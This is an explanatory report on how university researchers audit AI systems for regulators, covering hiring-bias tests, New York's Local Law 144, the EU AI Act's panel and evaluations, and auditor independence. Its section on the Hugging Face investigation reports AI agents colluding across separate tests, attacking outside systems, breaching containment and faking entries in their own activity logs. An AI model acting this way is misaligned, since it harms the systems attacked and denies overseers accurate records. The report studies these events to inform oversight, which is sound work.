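# Independent academic auditing of AI systems for regulators: security, privacy and discrimination

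## What an audit for a regulator is and why academics are asked

An audit of an AI system systematically tests it against a stated claim, rule or standard and reports the findings. The auditor carries out the test and may be, for example, an employee, a consultancy, a journalist or a university laboratory. The audited organisation is the company or public body whose system the auditor tests. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to enforce rules on that organisation. Regulators often want an audit's findings but lack the staff or tools to produce them, so they ask university researchers.

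In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trace the latest calls for independent oversight to a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots and to incidents such as autonomous OpenAI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. New York City, California and the EU already have laws that require audits or something similar.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count a study of an AI system as an audit only if it has a specific target, a stated expectation to measure it against, and an auditor who is separate from the team that built the system. Their definition excludes a paper about fairness in general that examines no particular product. A company under financial audit has to hand over its books. AI auditors, by contrast, mostly work from the outside, without the organisation's cooperation, as the computer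 scientist Danaé Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026).

### From matched applicants to algorithms

This practice of auditing from the outside comes from social science, where "audit" has long meant a kind of field experiment. Researchers create two applicants who match on everything that ought to matter, change one trait such as race, send them to real employers or landlords, and count the responses. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits economists at the US housing department with developing the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords, while *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates its beginnings to the 1950s. In a well-known example from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that had either white-sounding or Black-sounding names but were otherwise similar.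 Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback, a gap that qualifications could not explain.

Competing airlines carried out an early audit of an algorithm. American Airlines ran SABRE, a booking system that travel agents used for many airlines' flights, and rival carriers noticed that their flights kept disappearing from the results. They compiled the evidence, and a federal regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, opened an investigation in 1983. American's president told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the Board required operators of such systems to disclose how they ranked flights.

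In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues brought the two histories together by proposing audit studies of internet platforms. They set out five designs: read the code, collect users' own experiences, send automated queries, create fake users, or recruit real people as testers. They doubted that reading the code would work, because an algorithm's behavior depends on the data it processes. They also noted that the old housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, while an audit of a search engine focuses on a single company, which will probably fight back. This makes the researcher's work more like a prosecutor's investigation.

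### Who carries out the audit

An organisation can audit its own system, and its staff are best placed to examine it and can get faults fixed. Amazon, for example, dropped a planned hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, as was widely reported in 2018. But *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, treats that case as an exception, since companies seldom publish the findings of such reviews. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that enforcing internal audits depends on the goodwill of the organisation that conducts them.

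A company can also pay a firm to audit its AI system. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and for requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

An outside auditor has no contract with the audited organisation. As an outsider, the newsroom ProPublica showed that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Outsiders can publish what they like, but they struggle to get the information they need for a thorough test.

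People in the field call these first-, second- and third-party audits. The terms "internal" and "external" are used much less consistently. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) classify a consultancy hired by the audited organisation as an external auditor. Birhane and colleagues would call the same consultancy internal, because it has a contract with the organisation it audits. Anyone who reads that a system has passed an "external audit" should therefore ask who chose the auditor and who paid. A university team that works for a regulator and has no contract with the audited organisation is external under both definitions.

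### Discrimination, privacy and security

In an invented example, a retailer gets far more job applications than its recruiters can read. It trains a model on 200,000 past applications and uses it to rank each new batch, so that recruiters can start at the top. The regulator receives complaints but has nobody who can test the model, so it asks a university team for an audit. The team could test the model for security, privacy or discrimination.

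To test for discrimination, the team would compare how often women and men, or applicants of different ethnic backgrounds, rank high enough to get an interview. A common measure is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the most favoured group's rate. If 10% of men and 8% of women get interviews, the ratio for women is 0.8. The ratio shows how much outcomes differ, but not why they differ or whether the law forbids the difference.

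An auditor assessing a model's privacy examines what it reveals about the people in its training data. Each of those 200,000 applicants gave a work history, and perhaps an explanation of a long illness, to get one job. A model can retain traces of such records, and someone who queries it cleverly may be able to tell that a particular person once applied, or recover some of what that person wrote. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can extract training data from some models through the ordinary interface that other software uses to query them. Whether the retailer had any right to keep the old applications is a separate question, which the regulator can investigate without testing the model.

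Security concerns what an attacker can make a system do. An applicant might learn which phrases raise a CV's ranking and add them in white text that recruiters won't see. A competitor might submit thousands of fake applications to copy the model. Unlike discrimination, which can be unintentional, an attack is always deliberate, so a security finding means little until the auditor has said who the attacker is and what they can do.

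### What the regulator needs

A research paper about the retailer's model succeeds if it shows something new. The regulator has to decide whether to act against the retailer, so it needs an answer to a legal question, which may not be the one a researcher would have picked.

New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, shows how different an important research finding can be from proof that a law was broken. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about that audit is public, and candidates or employees have been given notices. None of these conditions sets a limit on the gap between groups. A researcher who found an enormous gap would have found something important,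 and possibly a breach of another law, but the gap alone would not break this one.

The legal question can also extend beyond the model. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 joint discussion paper from the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, stresses that regulators care about the whole process behind a decision, including any human review. For the retailer, that means asking whether recruiters ever read past the first page of the ranking.

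The evidence then has to hold up when the audited organisation's lawyers and experts go after it. Cen and Alur offer a useful way to think about this, which is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test:

- Suppose the law presumes that the retailer complies. That presumption is the null hypothesis, and the regulator carries the burden of showing that the data would be very surprising if it were true.
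- How surprising is a threshold, and someone should fix it before looking at the results. At 5%, if every assumption of the test holds, up to about five in every hundred compliant employers would face a wrong finding of breach. A stricter threshold spares more of them, but with the same amount of data it also lets more offenders through.
- If the law instead makes the retailer prove that its model complies, the same ambiguous data count against the retailer.

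A statistician can work out the consequences of each of these choices, but the choices are for the law and the regulator to make. Agreed standards matter for the same reason. The DRCF paper warns that without them an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice". It also helps if a court can follow the method. Sandvig and colleagues observe that traditional audit studies used coin tosses and simple percentages partly so that lawyers and judges could understand them.

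The answer also has to arrive in time. If the retailer retrains its model every spring, a finding about last year's version may still make a good paper, but it gives the regulator much less to act on. Some rules set a strict deadline. The EU's AI Act, as Cen and Alur summarize it, requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they reach the market.

### Why regulators look outside

New York also offers recent evidence of how poorly a regulator can do its own checking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement system "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted and identified one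 issue of non-compliance. The state auditors identified at least 17 potential issues in the same 32. They also called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

The 17 potential violations have not been confirmed. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all of the 17, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm advises employers on such audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. Still, a gap between one and 17 on the same documents is hard to explain by differences of judgement alone.

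DCWP blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, but the Comptroller also found that it had not consulted the city's own Office of Technology and Innovation when judging possible violations. The city therefore did not necessarily need professors, since a regulator that ignores the experts it already has could also ignore a university's. DCWP has since promised to consult that office and accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full.

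Outside researchers were involved anyway. DCWP's 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and included only employers that had posted something. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law, is named for cases where the public cannot tell whether an employer complies. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, or may have concluded that the law does not cover its software.

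The shortage extends beyond one city. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that US regulators lacked the capacity to audit algorithms themselves, and pointed to a bill in Congress that would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts.

### The case for academics, and the case against

Academics mainly contribute method. The US standards institute, NIST, tested facial recognition products for years without measuring whether their errors differed by race. Raji and colleagues contrast that record with Gender Shades, an audit by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that systems for classifying gender from photographs were much more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. When NIST did measure differences by race, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

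Expertise can help even before any testing starts. Metaxa describes a human rights lawyer who was negotiating a settlement over a social media platform's allegedly discriminatory content filters. The platform had told the lawyer that it could neither reduce the bias nor track improvement. Metaxa could confirm that improvement was possible and describe the evaluations the lawyer should ask for.

Academics can also give the retailer bad news without losing their next contract, at least when the audited organisation isn't paying them. By contrast, Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later proved central to the company's plans.

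However, academics have a reputation for being slow, and their careers depend on publications. Journal editors want new methods, but a regulator would often prefer an old one that courts already trust. There is some evidence of this mismatch. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that only some audits lead to consequences such as a product recall or a change of policy. Their sample comes mostly from computing conferences, so it could easily miss work that researchers did quietly for a regulator. Still, the finding suggests that most academics have had little practice in writing for someone who must act on the result.

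Funding is another concern, because industry pays for a good deal of academic work on AI. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University audited the candidate-screening software of the company pymetrics, and the study passed peer review at a leading conference on fairness in computing. Pymetrics had paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. When it advertised the result as a "third-party audit", many members of that research community objected in an open letter. None of this shows that the findings were wrong, but a regulator that knew only that university researchers had done the work would have been unaware of the company's funding and its employees' co-authorship.

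## The ways academics come to work for a regulator

Academics mostly come to work for a regulator in five ways. They sit on an official panel, work in a standing partnership with a government technical unit, do commissioned work (sometimes through a pool of approved experts), give expert evidence in an enforcement case, or start an audit themselves and let a regulator use the results. The route largely determines who pays them, what they can demand from the audited organisation and whether they may publish.

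### A seat on an official panel

The EU's AI Act has a very formal version of this. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

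The Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts to support the Office. The European Commission announced 60 appointments on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and says most members work in academia. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the University of Cambridge, and two colleagues from his research centre are also members. Recruitment was slow. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications opened in June 2025 and closed that September, almost nine months before the appointments.

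Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor cannot pass the job to a doctoral student.

The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category. That category covers the most capable models and brings extra duties. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel, 31 of the 60, must approve it. The Office can ask for more information before the alert counts as complete. It then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, seek changes from the developer or close the alert.

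Getting documents from a developer takes more steps. The member in charge of a task, the rapporteur, needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can refuse, but if it agrees, the Commission sends the request. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task see the reply, for a limited time. These rules protect trade secrets, but they also prevent a member who notices something odd about a model from simply asking the company about it under the panel's authority.

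Members receive travel expenses, but they are paid for their work only as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks the AI Office requested, so the rules provide no pay for time spent on an unrequested alert. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Members also sign a confidentiality declaration, so an academic who learns something striking through the panel may never be able to write a paper about it.

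During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. The rule covers members' own contracts but does not specify what happens when a company funds a member's laboratory through the university. A regulator that borrows these rules should add a provision for such funding.

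So far the panel has advised on enforcement but has not audited anything. It contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations' systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every instance of a model breaching containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

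National authorities that enforce the AI Act can also ask for the panel's help, and their requests need not concern general-purpose models. If the retailer from the earlier example were in the EU, such an authority could apply to the AI Office, which would weigh the request against the panel's capacity. If the Office agreed, the Commission would appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. But the Commission recruited the panel mainly for knowledge of general-purpose models, so few members may know much about discrimination in hiring.

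### Testing a model on the Commission's behalf

The power to test a model comes from Article 92 of the Act, not from a seat on the panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. An expert who tests a model's compliance is conducting an audit, although the Act calls it an evaluation.

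These experts could see far more than a panel member can. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

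The Commission can find experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through public procurement. It can also appoint panel members directly, which is probably the quickest option. In judging independence, it must consider an expert's contracts with the developer concerned, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. Under the rules, none of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert.

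The developer can object to an expert, but an objection justifies ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. University groups may have more trouble with security, since the Commission has to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The chapter on evaluations sets no fee and gives experts no right to publish, so an academic should agree on a fee and publication rights before accepting.

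These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, and its visible enforcement work was still limited to gathering information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. If the formal answers also fall short, the Office would have grounds for an evaluation, although some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' testing.

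The practical details also remain open. On 23 November the panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations. Four days later, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who spend an extended period inside a company with employee-like access. The Office wanted views on what these evaluators should see, how long they should stay and what they should be able to publish. Article 92 therefore provides strong legal powers, but anyone who plans to use it soon will have no precedent to follow.

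### A standing technical partnership

In 2020 the French government created PEReN (Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique), a central team made up largely of data scientists. It works for several regulators, including the data protection regulator (CNIL), the media regulator (Arcom) and the competition authority. An authority brings PEReN a question about a platform, and PEReN develops the tools and does the analysis. PEReN cannot fine anyone, so enforcement stays with the authority.

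A French law of October 2021 lets PEReN automatically collect publicly accessible platform data for its own experiments, and platforms cannot use their terms of service to stop it. A university team working alone usually has to worry about those terms.

Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, has a project called Regalia that develops software for regulators to test platforms' algorithms, such as those that rank products or set prices. The software works largely by sending queries and analysing the answers. Inria and PEReN also work with CNIL on PANAME, a tool for testing whether models leak personal data.

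PEReN also hosts doctoral researchers. Augustin Godinot, for example, did doctoral work with both Inria and PEReN, and published research on companies that manipulate their answers to auditors. A student in this position can publish general methods, but findings about a particular company normally belong to the authority that asked for them.

Public money supports both bodies, so they don't have to find a funder for each complaint. A partnership like this takes years to build, and a French doctorate alone usually takes about three, but the tools from one case can speed up the next. The partners' needs may still differ, since a doctoral student needs a new problem and the regulator may urgently need someone to repair last year's data-collection script. PEReN can be a neutral tester of a shopping platform, but it would look less independent if it audited a ministry, because it belongs to the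 central government.

### A pool of experts or a single commission

A regulator that needs outside help only occasionally can hire experts by the project. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, runs a Support Pool of Experts, through which it pays outside experts for defined pieces of work that will help those authorities. The experts gain no investigative powers, so they can access a company's system only through an authority that has those powers.

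The pool's published work on AI consists mostly of methods and guidance. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder of the auditing company Eticas, wrote a checklist for auditing AI systems, which the Board published in 2024. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote a report on evaluating bias, published in 2025. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, analysed data protection authorities' past decisions for the Board. None of these reports includes a test of a named company's system. The pool can also support individual investigations, but an authority often has good reason to keep that work confidential.

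The Board puts reports on its website with a notice that the views are the author's own. The notice gives experts some freedom to write things the Board would not endorse, but it also makes their reports easier for a company's lawyers to dismiss.

A regulator can also skip the pool and commission one team directly, as in the retailer example. The two sides then agree on a timetable. A direct commission can fit the legal question closely, but the regulator has to write terms for everything that a panel's rules would otherwise cover, including confidentiality, conflicts of interest and publication.

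### Expert evidence in an enforcement case

A regulator that goes to court may need an academic to explain an algorithm to the judge. In its case against Google over advertising technology, the US Justice Department called Ramamoorthi Ravi, a professor of operations research and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified about the auctions in which Google's software sold advertising space as web pages loaded. One disputed feature, known as Last Look, had given Google's own exchange the best competing price before it bid.

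The government sued Google in January 2023, and the trial began in September 2024. In April 2025, the court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising technology markets. The judge heard many other witnesses and read many internal documents, so the ruling should not be credited to any one expert.

The party that hires an expert witness can often compel the audited organisation to disclose information, though the expert cannot. In US civil cases, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and data before trial. Experts can study this material under a court's confidentiality order, which may give them a better view of the system than any researcher could get from outside. They can rarely reuse it in a paper, although much of what they say in open court becomes public.

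The regulator pays its expert, and the other side will bring this up. Under the US federal rules, the expert's written report must disclose the fee, the expert's publications from the past ten years and any cases in which the expert testified in the past four years. The opposing lawyers, usually helped by their own experts, question the expert under oath.

A judge can also exclude the testimony altogether. The side offering it must show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges may consider factors such as a method's known or potential error rate. An academic who set the threshold for a finding before looking at the results will find it much easier to answer questions about that rate.

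### An audit that no regulator requested

Academics can begin an investigation without a regulator's request. *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, had 155 students check 391 employers' websites as job applicants would. The students found bias audits at 18 employers and the required notices at 13. The researchers had no special powers and needed no regulator's permission to publish. They tested whether employers followed the disclosure rules, not the hiring software itself.

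Cornell University, whose researchers led *Null Compliance*, was one source for the list of employers that the city agency reviewed. State auditors later found many more potential problems in that review than the agency had. The researchers gave the agency a useful starting point but had no say in how well it checked the employers.

This route suits problems that no regulator has noticed yet. Researchers have started audits of online advertising this way. Its main weakness is access, though some researchers in the EU can now get non-public platform data by applying for vetted status under the Digital Services Act. Researchers also bear the cost and legal risk themselves.

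A regulator that receives an audit like this should usually repeat the central test under its own powers. The audited organisation will ask how the researchers collected their data, and it may have changed the system since the audit. The researchers can make repeating the test easier by keeping their code, raw results and the date of every query.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Who starts it | What the academic can do | Who pays | Who may publish | Time |
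|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | AI Office, a national authority or panel members | Issue alerts; ask the AI Office to obtain documents | Commission, for requested tasks | Secretariat, minus confidential material | Almost a year to recruit; two weeks for the Office to handle a complete alert |
| Article 92 evaluation | AI Office | Test the model, with up to employee-level access | Rules set no fee | Rules give experts no right to publish | No public example yet |
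| Standing partnership (PEReN and Regalia) | A regulator or the partners | Use the partners' tools, and data the law lets PEReN collect | The state | Researchers for methods; the regulator for case findings | Years to build, then faster for each case |
| Pool or single commission | A regulator | Only what the regulator can obtain and share | The regulator or the pool | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
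| Expert evidence | A party to the case | Study material the other side must disclose | The party that calls the expert | Much of the testimony is public; the data often are not | 27 months to a ruling in the Google case |
| Self-started audit | The academics | Only what the public or a vetted researcher can do | The academics or their funders | The academics | The academics decide |

A single commission is probably best for the retailer's hiring model. The regulator has a fairly narrow question about one company, and a university team can answer it if the regulator uses its own powers to get the data. If complaints about hiring models keep arriving, a standing partnership starts to make more sense, because much of the software written to test one retailer could be reused on the next.

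A regulator that doesn't yet know how to test such models should start with a pool of experts, and ask them for a testing method before asking them to judge any particular organization. The Scientific Panel and Article 92 are better suited to questions about a general-purpose model that many companies build products on, such as whether it can break into computer systems.

If a court case is likely, the regulator should involve its lawyers before the first test. The academic who carries out a commissioned audit may become the expert witness, and the other side may then demand their drafts, emails and abandoned analyses. Some researchers will not want that, so the regulator should find out before they start.

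## Fixing the question, the terms and the auditor's independence

An audit like the one of the retailer's hiring model starts with a legal duty that nobody can test directly. "Must not discriminate" doesn't specify against whom, in what decision or by how much. The regulator and the university team first have to turn the duty into a claim that data could prove wrong, such as this one:

> From 1 May to 31 October 2026, version 4.2 of the retailer's model put women who applied online for shop-floor jobs in the top 10% of their batch at a rate at least 0.8 times the men's rate.

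Groups that test the most advanced AI models have reached a similar view. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research proposes building evaluations around attempts to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. OpenAI also wants evaluation reports to state the claim behind the test.

A regulator should take the claim that an audit tests from the law, because a company will prefer a claim that its system can meet. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups, using a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had collected images of people's faces.

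### What each choice leaves out

| Part of the claim | Choice for the retailer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A place in the top 10% of a batch | What recruiters do with the ranking, and who saw the job advertisement |
| Groups | Women and men | Older women as a group of their own, people who gave no answer, and traits such as ethnicity or disability |
| Population | People who completed an online application for a shop-floor job | People who gave up on the form, and applicants for other jobs |
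| Period | 1 May to 31 October 2026 | Anyone who applied earlier, possibly including the people who complained |
| Threshold | A selection-rate ratio of 0.8 | Smaller gaps, the reasons for a gap, and unfair treatment of one person |
| System version | Version 4.2, installed after the spring retraining | The version that replaces it next spring |

The outcome the regulator chooses to measure determines whether the audit can attribute a gap to the model or to the recruiters. A gap in interviews might come from the recruiters rather than the model, but an audit of rankings alone would miss any corrections recruiters make when they notice the model's bias. The team should ask for both ranking and interview records.

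The choice of population can reverse the result. Suppose 800 women and 200 men apply for shop-floor jobs, and the model puts 12% of the women and 16% of the men in the top group. For warehouse jobs, 200 women and 800 men apply, and the rates are 3% and 4%. The women's rate is 0.75 times the men's in both kinds of job. But if the team pools all the applicants, 10.2% of women and 6.4% of men reach the top group, so men appear worse off. This happens because most women applied for the jobs with the higher rates.

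The threshold depends on the fairness measure. In one of their experiments, Goyal and colleagues use the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, not the ratio. Rates of 10% and 8% give a gap of two percentage points and a ratio of 0.8, while rates of 50% and 48% give the same gap but a ratio of 0.96.

The claim also needs a rule for handling chance variation. Suppose the model picks 50 of 500 men and 35 of 500 women, for a ratio of 0.7. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios compatible with the data at that confidence level, runs from about 0.46 to 1.06. This includes values above the 0.8 threshold, so the data don't refute the claim. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval runs from about 0.61 to just under 0.80, so the data do refute it. The regulator should decide in advance whether the estimate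 alone or the whole interval must fall below the threshold to refute the claim.

Even a clear refutation doesn't settle the legal case. The law may allow a gap that the retailer can justify by the needs of the job, and it may forbid rejecting even one woman for being a woman, whatever the overall ratio. The regulator's lawyers should therefore approve each row of the table before anyone sees results, and record the alternatives they rejected.

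### What the terms of reference must settle

The terms of reference are the written agreement on an audit's question, scope, powers, payment and publication. The regulator and the university sign them. The retailer usually doesn't, so anything the retailer has to do must rest on the regulator's legal powers. The terms should cover at least eight matters:

- Scope: which claims the team will test, and how it can ask to add others. If it stumbles on a leak of old applications, it should get a written answer within, say, five working days, and be free to report a refusal.
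- Access: which records and which parts of the system the team will get, by what date and under which legal power.
- Deadline: the clock should start when complete data arrive. If it starts at signature, the retailer gains from every week of delay.
- Payment: a fee that stays the same whatever the team finds. A team hoping for another commission might otherwise feel pressure to find a breach.
- Conflicts of interest: what each team member must declare, and a duty to update the declaration during the audit.
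- Confidentiality: what is secret, for how long, and from whom. The team must always be able to tell the regulator about a serious danger it finds.
- The company's right to comment: a fixed period for correcting errors of fact, with a public log of the changes that result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the most advanced AI companies, recommend such a chance to correct errors, without undue influence over the conclusions.
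- Publication: who decides, on what grounds and by when. The academics should at least be able to publish their methods and say that something is missing.

The right to widen the scope is easy to forget, because at the start everyone believes that they have chosen the right question.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on hacking tests found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), released the following month, describes their findings and the terms they worked under. No regulator commissioned the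 work, and it wasn't strictly an audit, because the researchers examined what had happened, not whether OpenAI had met a standard.

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned fixes would be effective. The period under review ended on 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date.

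The report therefore contains a lot of information about the agents but little about whether OpenAI had been careless, which a regulator would probably have asked first.

The amount of time the researchers had also affected what they found. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 80 records of agents' activity and got about 200 more while they were there. OpenAI later estimated that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the third visit gave them about 1,200 records, some of which they already had. That brought their coverage to a bit over 90%. They learned only then that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own records, which they found in at least 96 cases. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the report would have missed the faked entries if the company had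 held the researchers to the original two days.

The researchers could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its infrastructure themselves. They also could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers as well.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the researchers could describe the terms and state whether important information was missing. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they had marked it.

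The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Most of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them. For an auditor, relying on such tools is a conflict of interest that an ordinary declaration of shareholdings wouldn't reveal.

Wijk and colleagues depend on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They write with unusual openness that these concerns affected decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

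Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, also checked key findings, but they were working for OpenAI.

### Independence by permission

Academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had better terms in some respects. Meta, which owns both platforms, did not pay them. They registered their analysis plans in advance, and the lead academic authors had final say over the papers' content. Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics worked with material the company had prepared.

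Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for future collaborations. The academics didn't know enough about Meta's systems to know what to ask for, and Meta had little reason to tell them. An auditor with complete freedom to publish can still face this problem. A regulator can help by requiring the audited organisation to provide a full list of relevant data and system changes before the auditors settle their questions.

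A later dispute showed why changes to a system matter. One experiment compared Facebook's usual ranked feed with a chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to the ranking during the experiment. The result was still evidence about the feed people had at that time, but not necessarily about Facebook's normal feed. Naming the system version in the claim would have made this limit obvious.

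### Who selects and pays the auditor

Permission matters less if the company doesn't control who does the audit. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and found several ways to arrange this. In the US, public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private testers check children's toys. Whether the auditor is public or private usually determines whether the audited party pays.

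The best evidence for separating the two comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and that the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI system. Still, a regulator that lets the retailer choose and pay its auditor would be repeating the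 arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

A regulator can get some of the same protection by choosing the team itself and paying the university directly. It can recover the cost through a levy on the retailer, so that the retailer never pays the team.

Rotation means replacing the auditor after a set time, before it gets too close to the organization it audits. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step down after five years. Few university teams can audit a hiring model, and a new team has to learn the system from the beginning, so it may make more sense to change the lead researcher and keep the code.

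Under accreditation, a recognised body decides who is qualified to audit. This would help a regulator that can't judge applicants' technical skills, but a scheme with high fees and annual paperwork would suit consultancies better than a laboratory that does one audit every two years. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with different levels, and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

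They also propose other safeguards:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between industry and auditing, in either direction, wait for a cooling-off period.
- The field urgently explores ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

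Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to benefit from a larger market for audits, though these rules would restrict them too.

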